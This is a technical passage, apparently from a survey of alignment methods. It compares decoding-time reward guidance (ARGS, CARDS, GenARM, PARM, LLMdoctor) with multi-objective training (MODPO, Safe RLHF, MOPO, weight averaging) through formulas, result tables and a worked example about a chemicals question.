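The simplest estimate comes from an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ tokens that the base model finds most likely, append each to the text so far, and choose the one with the highest value of

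$$\ell(a\mid c)+\eta\,r(c,a)$$

where $\ell$ is the base model's own score for the token and η sets the strength of the guidance. ARGS therefore uses the reward of a text that stops at this token as an estimate of the finished answer's reward. But the reward model learned only from complete answers. "Never mix bleach with" is a poor answer to the household chemicals question and a good start to one.

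On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but the same reward model was used to steer decoding and to measure the result. GPT-4 rated ARGS's answers at least as good as greedy ones 64% of the time, and at least as good as those from ordinary random sampling only 54–55% of the time. Reward also fell when η was too large. Khanov and colleagues used η = 1.5 for answers of up to 128 tokens, but Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, found that this setting produced gibberish on a benchmark with longer answers, so they lowered it to 0.4.

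Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, try to score text only at sensible stopping points. Their method, CARDS, relies on the observation that a language model is usually confident within a phrase and uncertain about how the next one will begin. It ends a segment when the entropy of the next token passes a threshold, scores the text so far, and accepts the segment with probability

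$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\right\}$$

If the method rejects a segment, it samples another. The target reward τ rises as the answer gets longer. On HH-RLHF, scores at these stopping points agreed with human preferences more often than scores of fixed-length segments did, and they correlated better with the final reward.

This may not hold for longer answers. *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines best-of-$N$ with a tree search, reports that in a test on answers of more than 128 tokens, the reward after the first third had little correlation with the final reward, even when that third ended at a natural break. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, avoid the problem by scoring only finished answers. They add random noise to the base model's internal activations, see which noise leads to high rewards, and sample more noise like it.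 This reached higher rewards than best-of-$N$ with the same number of samples, but a user still has to wait for many complete answers.

### Learning to predict the final reward

Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) trains a separate network to estimate $Q_{\text{ref}}$. In one version, the base model writes complete answers and the network learns to predict each answer's final reward from every point in the answer. In the other, CD-Q, the network's estimate at each point is trained to match the average of its own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and only the estimate at the end of an answer is trained to match an actual reward.

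The network can guide every token, or it can choose among several sampled blocks of text. Mudgal and colleagues tested both on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small PaLM 2 model. Token-by-token guidance improved little on the trained baselines. Choosing among blocks worked much better, especially with larger blocks, but neither version matched best-of-$N$. The network's errors probably explain part of the shortfall. Even on finished answers, its scores matched human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from.

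### A reward model that predicts tokens

GenARM builds the reward model as a next-token predictor from the start. The reward of a response is its log-probability under a second language model, $\pi_r$, so it splits into a score for each token. Xu and colleagues train $\pi_r$ on ordinary preference pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenARM}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)-\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

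This is the DPO loss without the reference model, which is why the same $\pi_r$ can later guide different base models. Any reward can take this form. Dividing $e^{r}$ by its sum over all responses gives a probability distribution, and its logarithm differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry model ignores. During decoding, GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales:

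$$\pi(a\mid c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)\;\pi_r(a\mid c)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the answer to the chemicals question can begin with "Bleach", "Some" or "Sorry", and that this first token settles whether the answer will be full, cautious or a refusal. With $\beta_r=\beta=1$ and a reward model for helpfulness, the first step is:

| First token | Base model | Reward model | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
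| "Bleach" (full answer) | 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.333 | 0.784 |
| "Some" (cautious answer) | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.073 | 0.173 |
| "Sorry" (refusal) | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.042 |

The last column exactly matches the policy that training for helpfulness would produce, but only because one token determines the whole response. In the two-token example, where the first token only opens an answer or a refusal, GenARM gives (0.799, 0.176, 0.024), so refusals are little more than half as common as they should be. An exact rule would also account for how much the two models agree about the text that follows each token, which GenARM leaves out to save time. Xu and colleagues prove that GenARM can steer a base model to any distribution an ordinary reward model could, but the proof concerns probabilities of whole responses, not this token-by-token approximation.

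The strength of the guidance depends on both coefficients, since the method in effect multiplies whole-response probabilities by $e^{r/(\beta_r\beta)}$. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues set $\beta_r$ to 0.05 and $\beta$ to 1, so the penalty $\beta_r\beta$ was 0.05. The DPO model they compared it with used a penalty of 0.1.

### Forward passes and seconds

A forward pass is one run of a network, and ordinary decoding needs one for each token. The table shows the number of passes needed for a 128-token answer. The times are from Xu and colleagues, who used a base model and a reward model with 7 billion parameters (7B) each. Transfer-Q, which they also tested, tries ten candidates for each token and generates 20 more tokens after each one before scoring that candidate. The counts for CARDS are averages measured by Li and colleagues.

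| Method | Base model passes | Reward or value passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 128 | 0 | – |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 128 | 128 | – |
| GenARM | 128 | 128 | 7.3 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 128 | 1,280 | 7.7 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 87.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 2,048 | 16 | – |
| Transfer-Q | about 25,700 | 1,280 | 130.5 |

The number of passes does not reliably predict speed, because a computer can run some passes in parallel and reuse earlier calculations. ARGS needs ten times as many reward passes as GenARM but takes about the same time. The CARDS experiments reversed the order of ARGS and CARDS, with ARGS taking 143 seconds per answer and CARDS taking 45. Those experiments counted 40 candidates per token for ARGS instead of ten, but this fourfold difference is too small to explain the nearly twentyfold increase in its time. Speed comparisons in this field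 therefore depend heavily on how each team implemented the methods.

### GenARM against DPO and other decoding methods

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with a LLaMA-7B base model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| Transfer-Q against DPO | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
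| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |

GenARM leads DPO by about nine prompts, so the two are effectively level. It leads the other decoding methods by much more. The result for CARDS conflicts with the CARDS paper, where GPT-4 judged CARDS at least as good as DPO 79% of the time on the same dataset, compared with 46% here. The DPO baseline in the CARDS experiments was weak, raising the average score GPT-4 gave from 5.26 to only 5.52.

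In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether a small reward model could guide a much larger base model. They trained a 7B reward model on UltraFeedback, used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and measured win rates against the unguided 7B model on AlpacaEval 2. GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gained by training the whole model. When the comparison was with GPT-4's answers instead, this share was over 60% by length-adjusted win rate and 50% by raw win rate.

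Best-of-16 with a 7B reward model did better than both GenARM and the 70B DPO model on the length-adjusted comparison with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the length adjustment favours. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat best-of-16 at all three model sizes while generating one answer instead of 16.

### Several objectives

For several objectives, GenARM uses one reward model for each and raises its probabilities to a power set by the objective weights:

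$$\pi(a\mid c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)\prod_i\pi_r^{(i)}(a\mid c)^{w_i/\beta}$$

In the one-token example, equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness give the same policy as training on the combined reward. A user could change these weights before the next answer without retraining.

Xu and colleagues tested this on safety data with Alpaca-7B. GenARM offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging the weights of separately trained models. Its trade-offs were similar to those of multi-objective RLHF, which needs a new training run for each balance of these objectives. However, the two reward models did not share a scale. The coefficient ran from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and from 0 to 5 for harmlessness, so a developer would have to find a sensible range by experiment.

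Each extra objective also adds a reward model that must run for every token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them all with a single reward model that takes the objective weights as an input. They start from low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen matrix $\theta_0$. PARM puts a third matrix between them, part of which depends on the weights:

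$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\,B\,M(w)\,A$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. At each training step, PARM draws random weights $w$, computes the GenARM loss on the data for each objective, and minimises the weighted sum. The model thus learns a range of trade-offs between the objectives in one run.

The next table compares the two methods. Mean inner product is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its objective weight, averaged over many choices of weights.

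| Setting | GenARM hypervolume | PARM hypervolume | GenARM mean inner product | PARM mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B guiding 7B, two objectives | 99.3 | 113.4 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| 7B guiding 65B, two objectives | 114.8 | 121.7 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| 1.1B guiding 7B, three objectives | 44.4 | 82.1 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

PARM outperforms GenARM throughout, but the GenARM baseline may be weak. In the first setting, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two epochs and GenARM's reward models for one. They also used the same $\beta_r$ for both objectives, whereas Xu and colleagues had used 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Lin and colleagues present mean inner product as a measure of how closely answers follow the weights, but it also rises if every reward rises.

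The theory behind PARM has a similar limit. Lin and colleagues show that it finds Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the training losses, which are not quite the same as trade-offs between rewards. In the running example with equal weights, the combined reward of the full answer is 0.25 below that of the cautious one. PARM would learn a gap of 0.17, because it averages the two groups' preference probabilities instead of their rewards. PARM is also only modestly faster than GenARM. With three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to write 512 tokens and GenARM took 48, since the base model accounts for most of the computation in both.

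### Faster guidance and better token scores

Speculative sampling is a standard way to speed up a large model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the two models find it, so that the final text follows the large model's distribution. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, train the draft model with DPO and change the acceptance probability to

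$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(a\mid c)}\right\}$$

where $\pi_{\text{draft}}$ is the draft model *before* DPO. The comparison therefore corrects for the small model's weaker command of language but leaves its learned preferences in place. No reward model has to run during decoding.

Li and colleagues prove that this reproduces the RLHF optimum, but they assume that DPO multiplies the draft model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ without rescaling. With rescaling, the result is only approximate. If the draft model starts at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in the one-token example, the method gives (0.751, 0.200, 0.049) instead of (0.784, 0.173, 0.042).

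On OPT-13B, it reached a reward of 4.06 in 13.6 seconds, while best-of-5 reached 3.49 in 69.4 seconds. On Llama-3-8B, it was over five times as fast as best-of-10 but reached a lower reward (6.14 against 6.37). It was slower than ordinary decoding on all three models tested, taking 10.7 seconds instead of 6.5 on Llama-3-8B.

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to improve GenARM's token scores, arguing that GenARM can credit neutral words such as "and" because it has to spread one preference judgement over a whole response. LLMdoctor prompts the base model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, then measures how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Tokens with large differences receive a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and the rest receive zero. A small "doctor" model then learns to make its probability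 for every stretch of text match a score built from these rewards. Decoding multiplies the doctor model's probabilities by the base model's, as in GenARM.

On HH-RLHF, LLMdoctor won 61.0% of comparisons with DPO and 62.1% with GenARM, counting ties as half a win. A 70B model guided by a 7B doctor model won 82.5% of length-adjusted comparisons with the unguided 7B model, and a fully trained 70B DPO model won 82.0%. The difference is too small to matter, but matching DPO at this size improves on GenARM.

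Shen and colleagues also argue that GenARM's performance is limited because the guided model ends up imitating the small reward model. Their proof covers only the limit of infinitely strong guidance. At ordinary strengths, the base model still influences the choice of every token. LLMdoctor also multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the proof applies to it as well.

### Can decoding replace training?

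For a small model with one fixed set of preferences, steering during decoding saves little compute. In the HH-RLHF experiment, GenARM and DPO each fine-tuned a 7B model for one epoch. The DPO model could then run alone, while GenARM had to run two 7B models to generate each token. The reward model must also use the same tokenizer as the base model, which restricts the choice of models.

The case for steering during decoding is stronger when the base model is too large to train or users want different balances of objectives. A 7B reward model adds relatively little computation to a 70B base model, and GenARM and LLMdoctor both achieved most of DPO's improvement at that size. The evidence comes mainly from short chat answers judged by AI models. The reward model's errors on unfinished text are likely to matter more in long answers, where an early mistake affects everything that follows.

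Developers can also apply controlled decoding to a model already trained with DPO. When Mudgal and colleagues did this, choosing among eight blocks at a time gave about the same balance of quality and drift as choosing among 32 with the model without DPO training.

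## Training one model for each balance of objectives (MODPO)

GenARM users can change the objective weights before every request, but they must run at least one extra model for each token. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) avoids this by balancing the objectives during training. A developer trains one reward model per objective, chooses the weights, and runs ordinary RLHF on the combined reward $r_w=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$. The equal-weights policy from the running example, (0.461, 0.355, 0.184), is MORLHF's solution at β = 1. Any other balance needs another full reinforcement learning run. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, still trains one model per balance but replaces each reinforcement learning run with a slightly modified DPO run.

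### Turning the other objectives into a margin

The derivation starts from DPO's substitution, applied to the weighted reward. With $s(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the best policy satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)=\beta\,s(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Raters usually judge one objective at a time, so there are no preference pairs for the weighted sum. There are pairs for some single objective $k$, and solving for its reward gives

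$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\,s(y)+\beta\log Z(x)-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels as usual. The MODPO loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big[r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big]\bigg)\bigg]$$

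The second term is the margin. Reward models for the other objectives supply it, and they stay fixed while the policy trains.

Suppose the pairs record helpfulness and a reward model supplies harmlessness, with equal weights and β = 1. The full answer's helpfulness is 2 points above the refusal's, so the expression inside $\sigma$ should equal 2. The margin alone provides this, because the refusal is 2 points more harmless. Training therefore doesn't need to change the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and the MORLHF policy also preserves it, cutting both by 8%. Between the full and cautious answers, the margin provides 1.5 but the helpfulness gap is only 1, so training has to shift probability towards the cautious answer to bring the expression down to 1.

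The loss is lowest when this expression matches the raters' true preferences on every pair, and the derivation shows that MORLHF's best policy achieves this. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, under DPO's usual assumptions of plentiful data and a flexible model. An error in the harmlessness reward model shifts both optima by the same amount.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a developer who already has a reward model for every objective can use random labels instead of human preferences. If a coin toss decides the winner of each pair, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, and the policy's log-ratios then match the weighted rewards supplied through the margin.

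### MODPO against MORLHF

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on BeaverTails, starting from Alpaca-7B and training at six balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. When pretrained reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a safe response that reinforcement learning easily finds. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 it also drifted further from the reference model. MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO, one that averaged the weights of two separately trained models and one that summed the two objectives' DPO losses.

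In the experiments with real human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because the prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better front. The plots combine checkpoints from throughout training and omit results that are not on any front, so they show the best trade-offs each method reached but not how reliably a given weight produces a given trade-off.

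The second task was answering questions from Wikipedia passages. The objectives were overall human preference and either relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO outperformed MORLHF at similar KL for all three pairings. Scoring used the same reward models that MORLHF had trained on, which should have favoured MORLHF. Some MODPO models with a high weight on accuracy or completeness learned to copy passages, which satisfies both objectives without answering the question especially well.

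Training one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU-hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. On question answering, MODPO took 9.4 GPU-hours and MORLHF took 34.0. MODPO therefore saves just over 70% of the computation for each model, but it still requires a separate model for each balance of objectives.

Some of those models may be unnecessary. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained MODPO models to combine helpfulness with each of several other objectives. They measured the conflict rate (the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favour different responses) and checked in which cases both scores rose above those of the reference model.

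| Objective paired with helpfulness | Source of labels | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 3% | All |
| Coherence | Humans | 7% | All |
| Complexity | Humans | 20% | Two of five |
| Brevity | Humans | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | None |

For the human-labelled data, the conflict rate predicted the outcome well. A single model can serve both helpfulness and correctness, so users don't need a choice between them. The failures with GPT-4's labels were at least partly due to repetition rather than conflict between the objectives. Those models wrote answers of up to about 970 words, nearly all containing repeated phrases. Blocking repetition during decoding raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, although the same reward model scored every version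 and may simply give repetitive text lower scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to reach new balances by reusing the models they had already trained, but the results did not reliably match those of a model trained at the new weights.

### Do weighted sums miss good trade-offs?

A common objection to MORLHF and MODPO, repeated by Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, is that weighted sums cannot reach every point on the Pareto front. This is correct in some settings. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found that weighted sums favoured some regions of the front over others in small games such as Deep Sea Treasure, where more valuable treasures take longer to reach.

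For example, suppose the cautious answer scored only 0.8 on both objectives. Neither the full answer, at (2, 0), nor the refusal, at (0, 2), beats it on both. But its weighted sum is always 0.8, while one of the other two always has a weighted sum of at least 1, so no choice of weights selects it.

A language model, however, can give different answers on different occasions. The earlier coin toss between the full answer and the refusal averages 1 on each objective, which beats 0.8 on both. Choosing at random between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected rewards, so the achievable outcomes form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the front of such a set maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The same holds under a limit on KL, because a mixture's KL is never greater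 than the same weighted average of the two policies' KLs.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, present two toy problems as evidence that weighted sums miss large parts of the front. Both have an input $x$ and a response $y$ between 0 and 1. In the first, the rewards $e^x+\sqrt y-y$ and $-\sin x-y^2$ are concave in $y$, so varying the weights reaches every trade-off. In the second, the rewards $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$ are convex in $y$, so weighted sums select only $y=0$ or $y=1$. However, choosing between those two at random can beat any value in between on both objectives.

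In practice, β has to change with the weights to trace the front at a fixed KL. In the original example with β = 1, the KL is 0.19 with all the weight on helpfulness, 0.007 with equal weights and 0.30 with all the weight on harmlessness. Sweeping the weights at one β therefore compares policies that have drifted from the reference policy by very different amounts.

The objection is stronger for real networks. A model of limited size may be unable to represent a mixture of two others, so the outcomes a developer can reach by training single models need not form a convex set. The developer could fill the gaps by sending each request to one of two models at random, but this helps only if the goal is a good average. In the modified example, the coin toss gives the dangerous full answer half the time. Someone could reasonably prefer the cautious but mediocre answer to avoid that risk, and average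 scores do not capture this reason.

### Setting a floor

Developers can instead maximise one objective while keeping the others above a minimum. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to RLHF. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a cost above zero marks a response as unsafe. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they constrained the average cost instead and solved

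$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]+d\big)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the cost and $d$ adjusts how strict the limit is. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a weight on safety that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the policy meets the limit.

After three rounds of training, crowdworkers marked 2.45% of the model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. The model's helpfulness ratings also improved. The second and third rounds added prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers, so these improvements are not due to the constraint alone.

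Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with training under seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. None of the fixed weights did as well, even though in theory some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constrained problem. Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier may have made training smoother, or the best fixed weight may have been between the values they tested.

A limit on average harm can still allow many harmful responses. In the running example with β = 1, suppose a developer maximises helpfulness while requiring an average harmlessness of at least 1. The best policy is (0.393, 0.428, 0.179), so 39% of responses are the full answer, which has a harmlessness of 0. MORLHF would produce exactly the same policy with weights of 0.484 and 0.516 and a β of 0.484. Requiring *every* response to score at least 1 would rule out the full answer and give (0, 0.803, 0.197), which no finite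 weight can produce. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

### MOPO

MOPO, the method that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, sets floors without using reward models. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that raters prefer response $y$ to a typical alternative on the main objective, and $q_k(y)$ the same probability for secondary objective $k$. MOPO maximises the average of $p$, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of each $q_k$ above a floor $b_k$. The solution has a familiar form:

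$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,q_k(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is MORLHF's formula with win probabilities in place of rewards and the multipliers $\lambda_k$ as weights. The algorithm finds these weights for the floors the developer chooses.

Each training step first makes a deliberately low estimate of how well the policy does on each secondary objective, because a small dataset could make the policy look better than it is. If an estimate is below its floor, the algorithm raises the corresponding $\lambda_k$. It then fine-tunes the policy on the dataset's responses, weighting each one by the exponential factor in the formula. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy and resets each floor to a fixed fraction of the level the policy has reached.

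That last step can let the floor drop over time. If the fraction were 0.9 and performance fell to the floor each time, five resets would lower the floor to 59% of its original level. A developer with a definite safety standard would need to keep the floor fixed.

The table shows scores for Zephyr-7B trained on three objectives. PARM, the steerable reward model described earlier, works during decoding.

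| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO clearly beats MODPO here. According to the paper's abstract, MOPO Pareto-dominates the baselines, but PARM has a higher harmlessness score than MOPO. On the much smaller phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, compared with 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

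### Should some aims be constraints?

Bao and colleagues argue that a weighted sum lets a high score on one objective hide a serious violation of another. With equal weights in the running example, a response that scores 14 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness would get a combined reward of 2, higher than the cautious answer's 1.25. They recommend hard constraints, or a strict order of priority, where such a trade-off would be unacceptable. A 2026 position paper, *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, also separates objectives that people can trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. It describes retraining a large model for every balance as infeasible, an objection that applies to both MODPO and MORLHF.

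This is a strong argument for limits on individual responses, but it gives little support to the average limits in Safe RLHF and MOPO, which let safe responses offset harmful ones. A limit on each response also depends on the accuracy of the model that enforces it. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or unsafe, so a strict rule based on it would still allow some harmful responses and block some safe ones.

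### When objectives pull in opposite directions

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that training can stall at a poor compromise between objectives. A change that improves one objective often worsens another, and learning stops when the two gradients cancel. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), temporarily allows some changes that worsen an objective.

PLC computes each token's advantage $A_k$ separately for every objective $k$. It also computes $S_k$, a weighted sum of the token's advantages for the *other* objectives. If $A_k$ is negative but $S_k$ is not, PLC multiplies $A_k$ by

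$$m_k=2\,\sigma(-S_k/\tau)$$

which is close to zero when the other objectives benefit substantially. Otherwise $m_k$ is 1. PPO then trains on $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the ordinary weighted sum is zero, so the token has no effect on training. With τ = 0.05, PLC gives the harmlessness score almost no weight and reinforces the token with a signal of 0.5. It would do the same if the harmlessness advantage were −10, although the ordinary sum would then be −4.5. With only two objectives, no majority can outweigh either one, so PLC can reward the kind of exchange that Bao and colleagues warn about.

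The theory also does not reliably distinguish a poor compromise from a good one. Tan and colleagues define a trap as a point where the weighted gradients cancel but the other objectives could still improve at the expense of one. Such trade-offs exist wherever objectives conflict, including at the best policy for the chosen weights. For a model that could represent every policy, cancelling gradients would mean that training had finished.

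PLC nevertheless did well in the experiments. On HH-RLHF with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated PLC's answers 7.49 out of 10 on average for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every objective at once. Removing the leniency rule lowered rewards, which suggests that ordinary weighted training does stall in practice, although ignoring negative scores may also have let the policy drift further. The results varied irregularly with τ. When the objectives were humour and helpfulness, the two scores added up to 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at τ = 0.5 and 2.38 at τ = 1, so some of the differences may be noise between training runs.

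## Averaging the weights of separately trained models (rewarded soups)

A developer who wants to offer eleven balances of two objectives needs eleven MODPO models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only two. They train one model per objective from the same starting point, then average the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the model trained on reward $r_i$, the model for objective weights $w$ is

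$$\theta(w)=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

The merged model is the same size as each original, so it generates text just as fast, and changing the balance between objectives only requires averaging the weights again. If using the objective weights as coefficients does not give the desired behaviour, the developer can try other coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to one and keep the set that scores best on sample prompts. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) compared the training compute for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. Eleven MORLHF runs took 102 GPU-hours, while the two runs for a rewarded soup took 18.5.

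Averaging the weights gives exactly the MORLHF policy in the simplest case, where the parameters are just the log-probabilities of the responses. In the running example with three responses, averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness models equally, then rescaling, gives (0.461, 0.355, 0.184), the MORLHF policy for equal weights. This works because the best policy under reverse KL adds reward to log-probability, so averaging the log-probabilities also averages the rewards.

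### Linear mode connectivity

Real networks multiply the parameters of one layer by those of the next, so averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. In a toy network whose output is the product of two parameters, the settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. The settings (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.8) are close together, and their average, (2.1, 1.9), gives 3.99.

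Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier. For two networks $A$ and $B$ with similar loss $\mathcal{L}$, *BUMP* (2026) defines it as

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

Networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits the term to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues. They found that large image networks ended up connected if their training runs shared the first epochs, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022). The experiments in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) are closer to rewarded soups because they used pairs of image networks fine-tuned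 separately from the same pretrained weights. There was generally no barrier between the two networks, and some averages of their weights did slightly better than either network.

A shared start helps partly because fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only a little, so the separate runs stay close together. A shared start also keeps the neurons in matching positions. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the network's output, so two networks trained from scratch may learn the same features in different places. Averaging them then blends unrelated features. *BUMP* describes how Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) removed the barrier between separately trained networks by reordering the neurons of one to match the other.

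Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, show that averaging can work poorly without this alignment. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, so flipping the sign of both leaves its output unchanged. They flipped these signs in the last two layers of one of a pair of T5-large models. That model behaved as before, but averages of the pair became noticeably worse. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs like this, so the test is weak evidence of how often the method fails in practice.

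Earlier work on connectivity considered a single loss, whereas Rame and colleagues needed it to hold for several rewards at once. Writing $R_k(\theta)$ for a model's average score on objective $k$, they hypothesised that for every objective and every choice of coefficients

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the expected score from sending each request to one of the original models, chosen at random with probabilities $\lambda_i$. The merged model should therefore do at least as well on every objective as this random choice. *Rewarded soups* also hypothesises that the averaged models trace the whole Pareto front.

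The first condition is not necessary for a good result. In the running example, the equal-weights policy scores 0.90 for harmlessness, while choosing one of the two trained models by coin toss scores 0.92. The equal-weights policy is still the best for those weights under the KL penalty, because it stays much closer to the reference model.

### The original text experiments

Rame and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and trained it with PPO and low-rank adaptation. The tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. Each task used two publicly available reward models, and the assistant task had a second version with four. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy.

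In the two-reward experiments, the averaged models did better than the straight line between the two specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts. Their front also passed through the result of a multi-objective run trained on the equally weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues trained models at a full range of weights only for the two summarisation tasks. They calculated hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better here:

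| Task | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups left about 8% more area uncovered on news and 1% less on Reddit, which is a strong result given that they required only two training runs.

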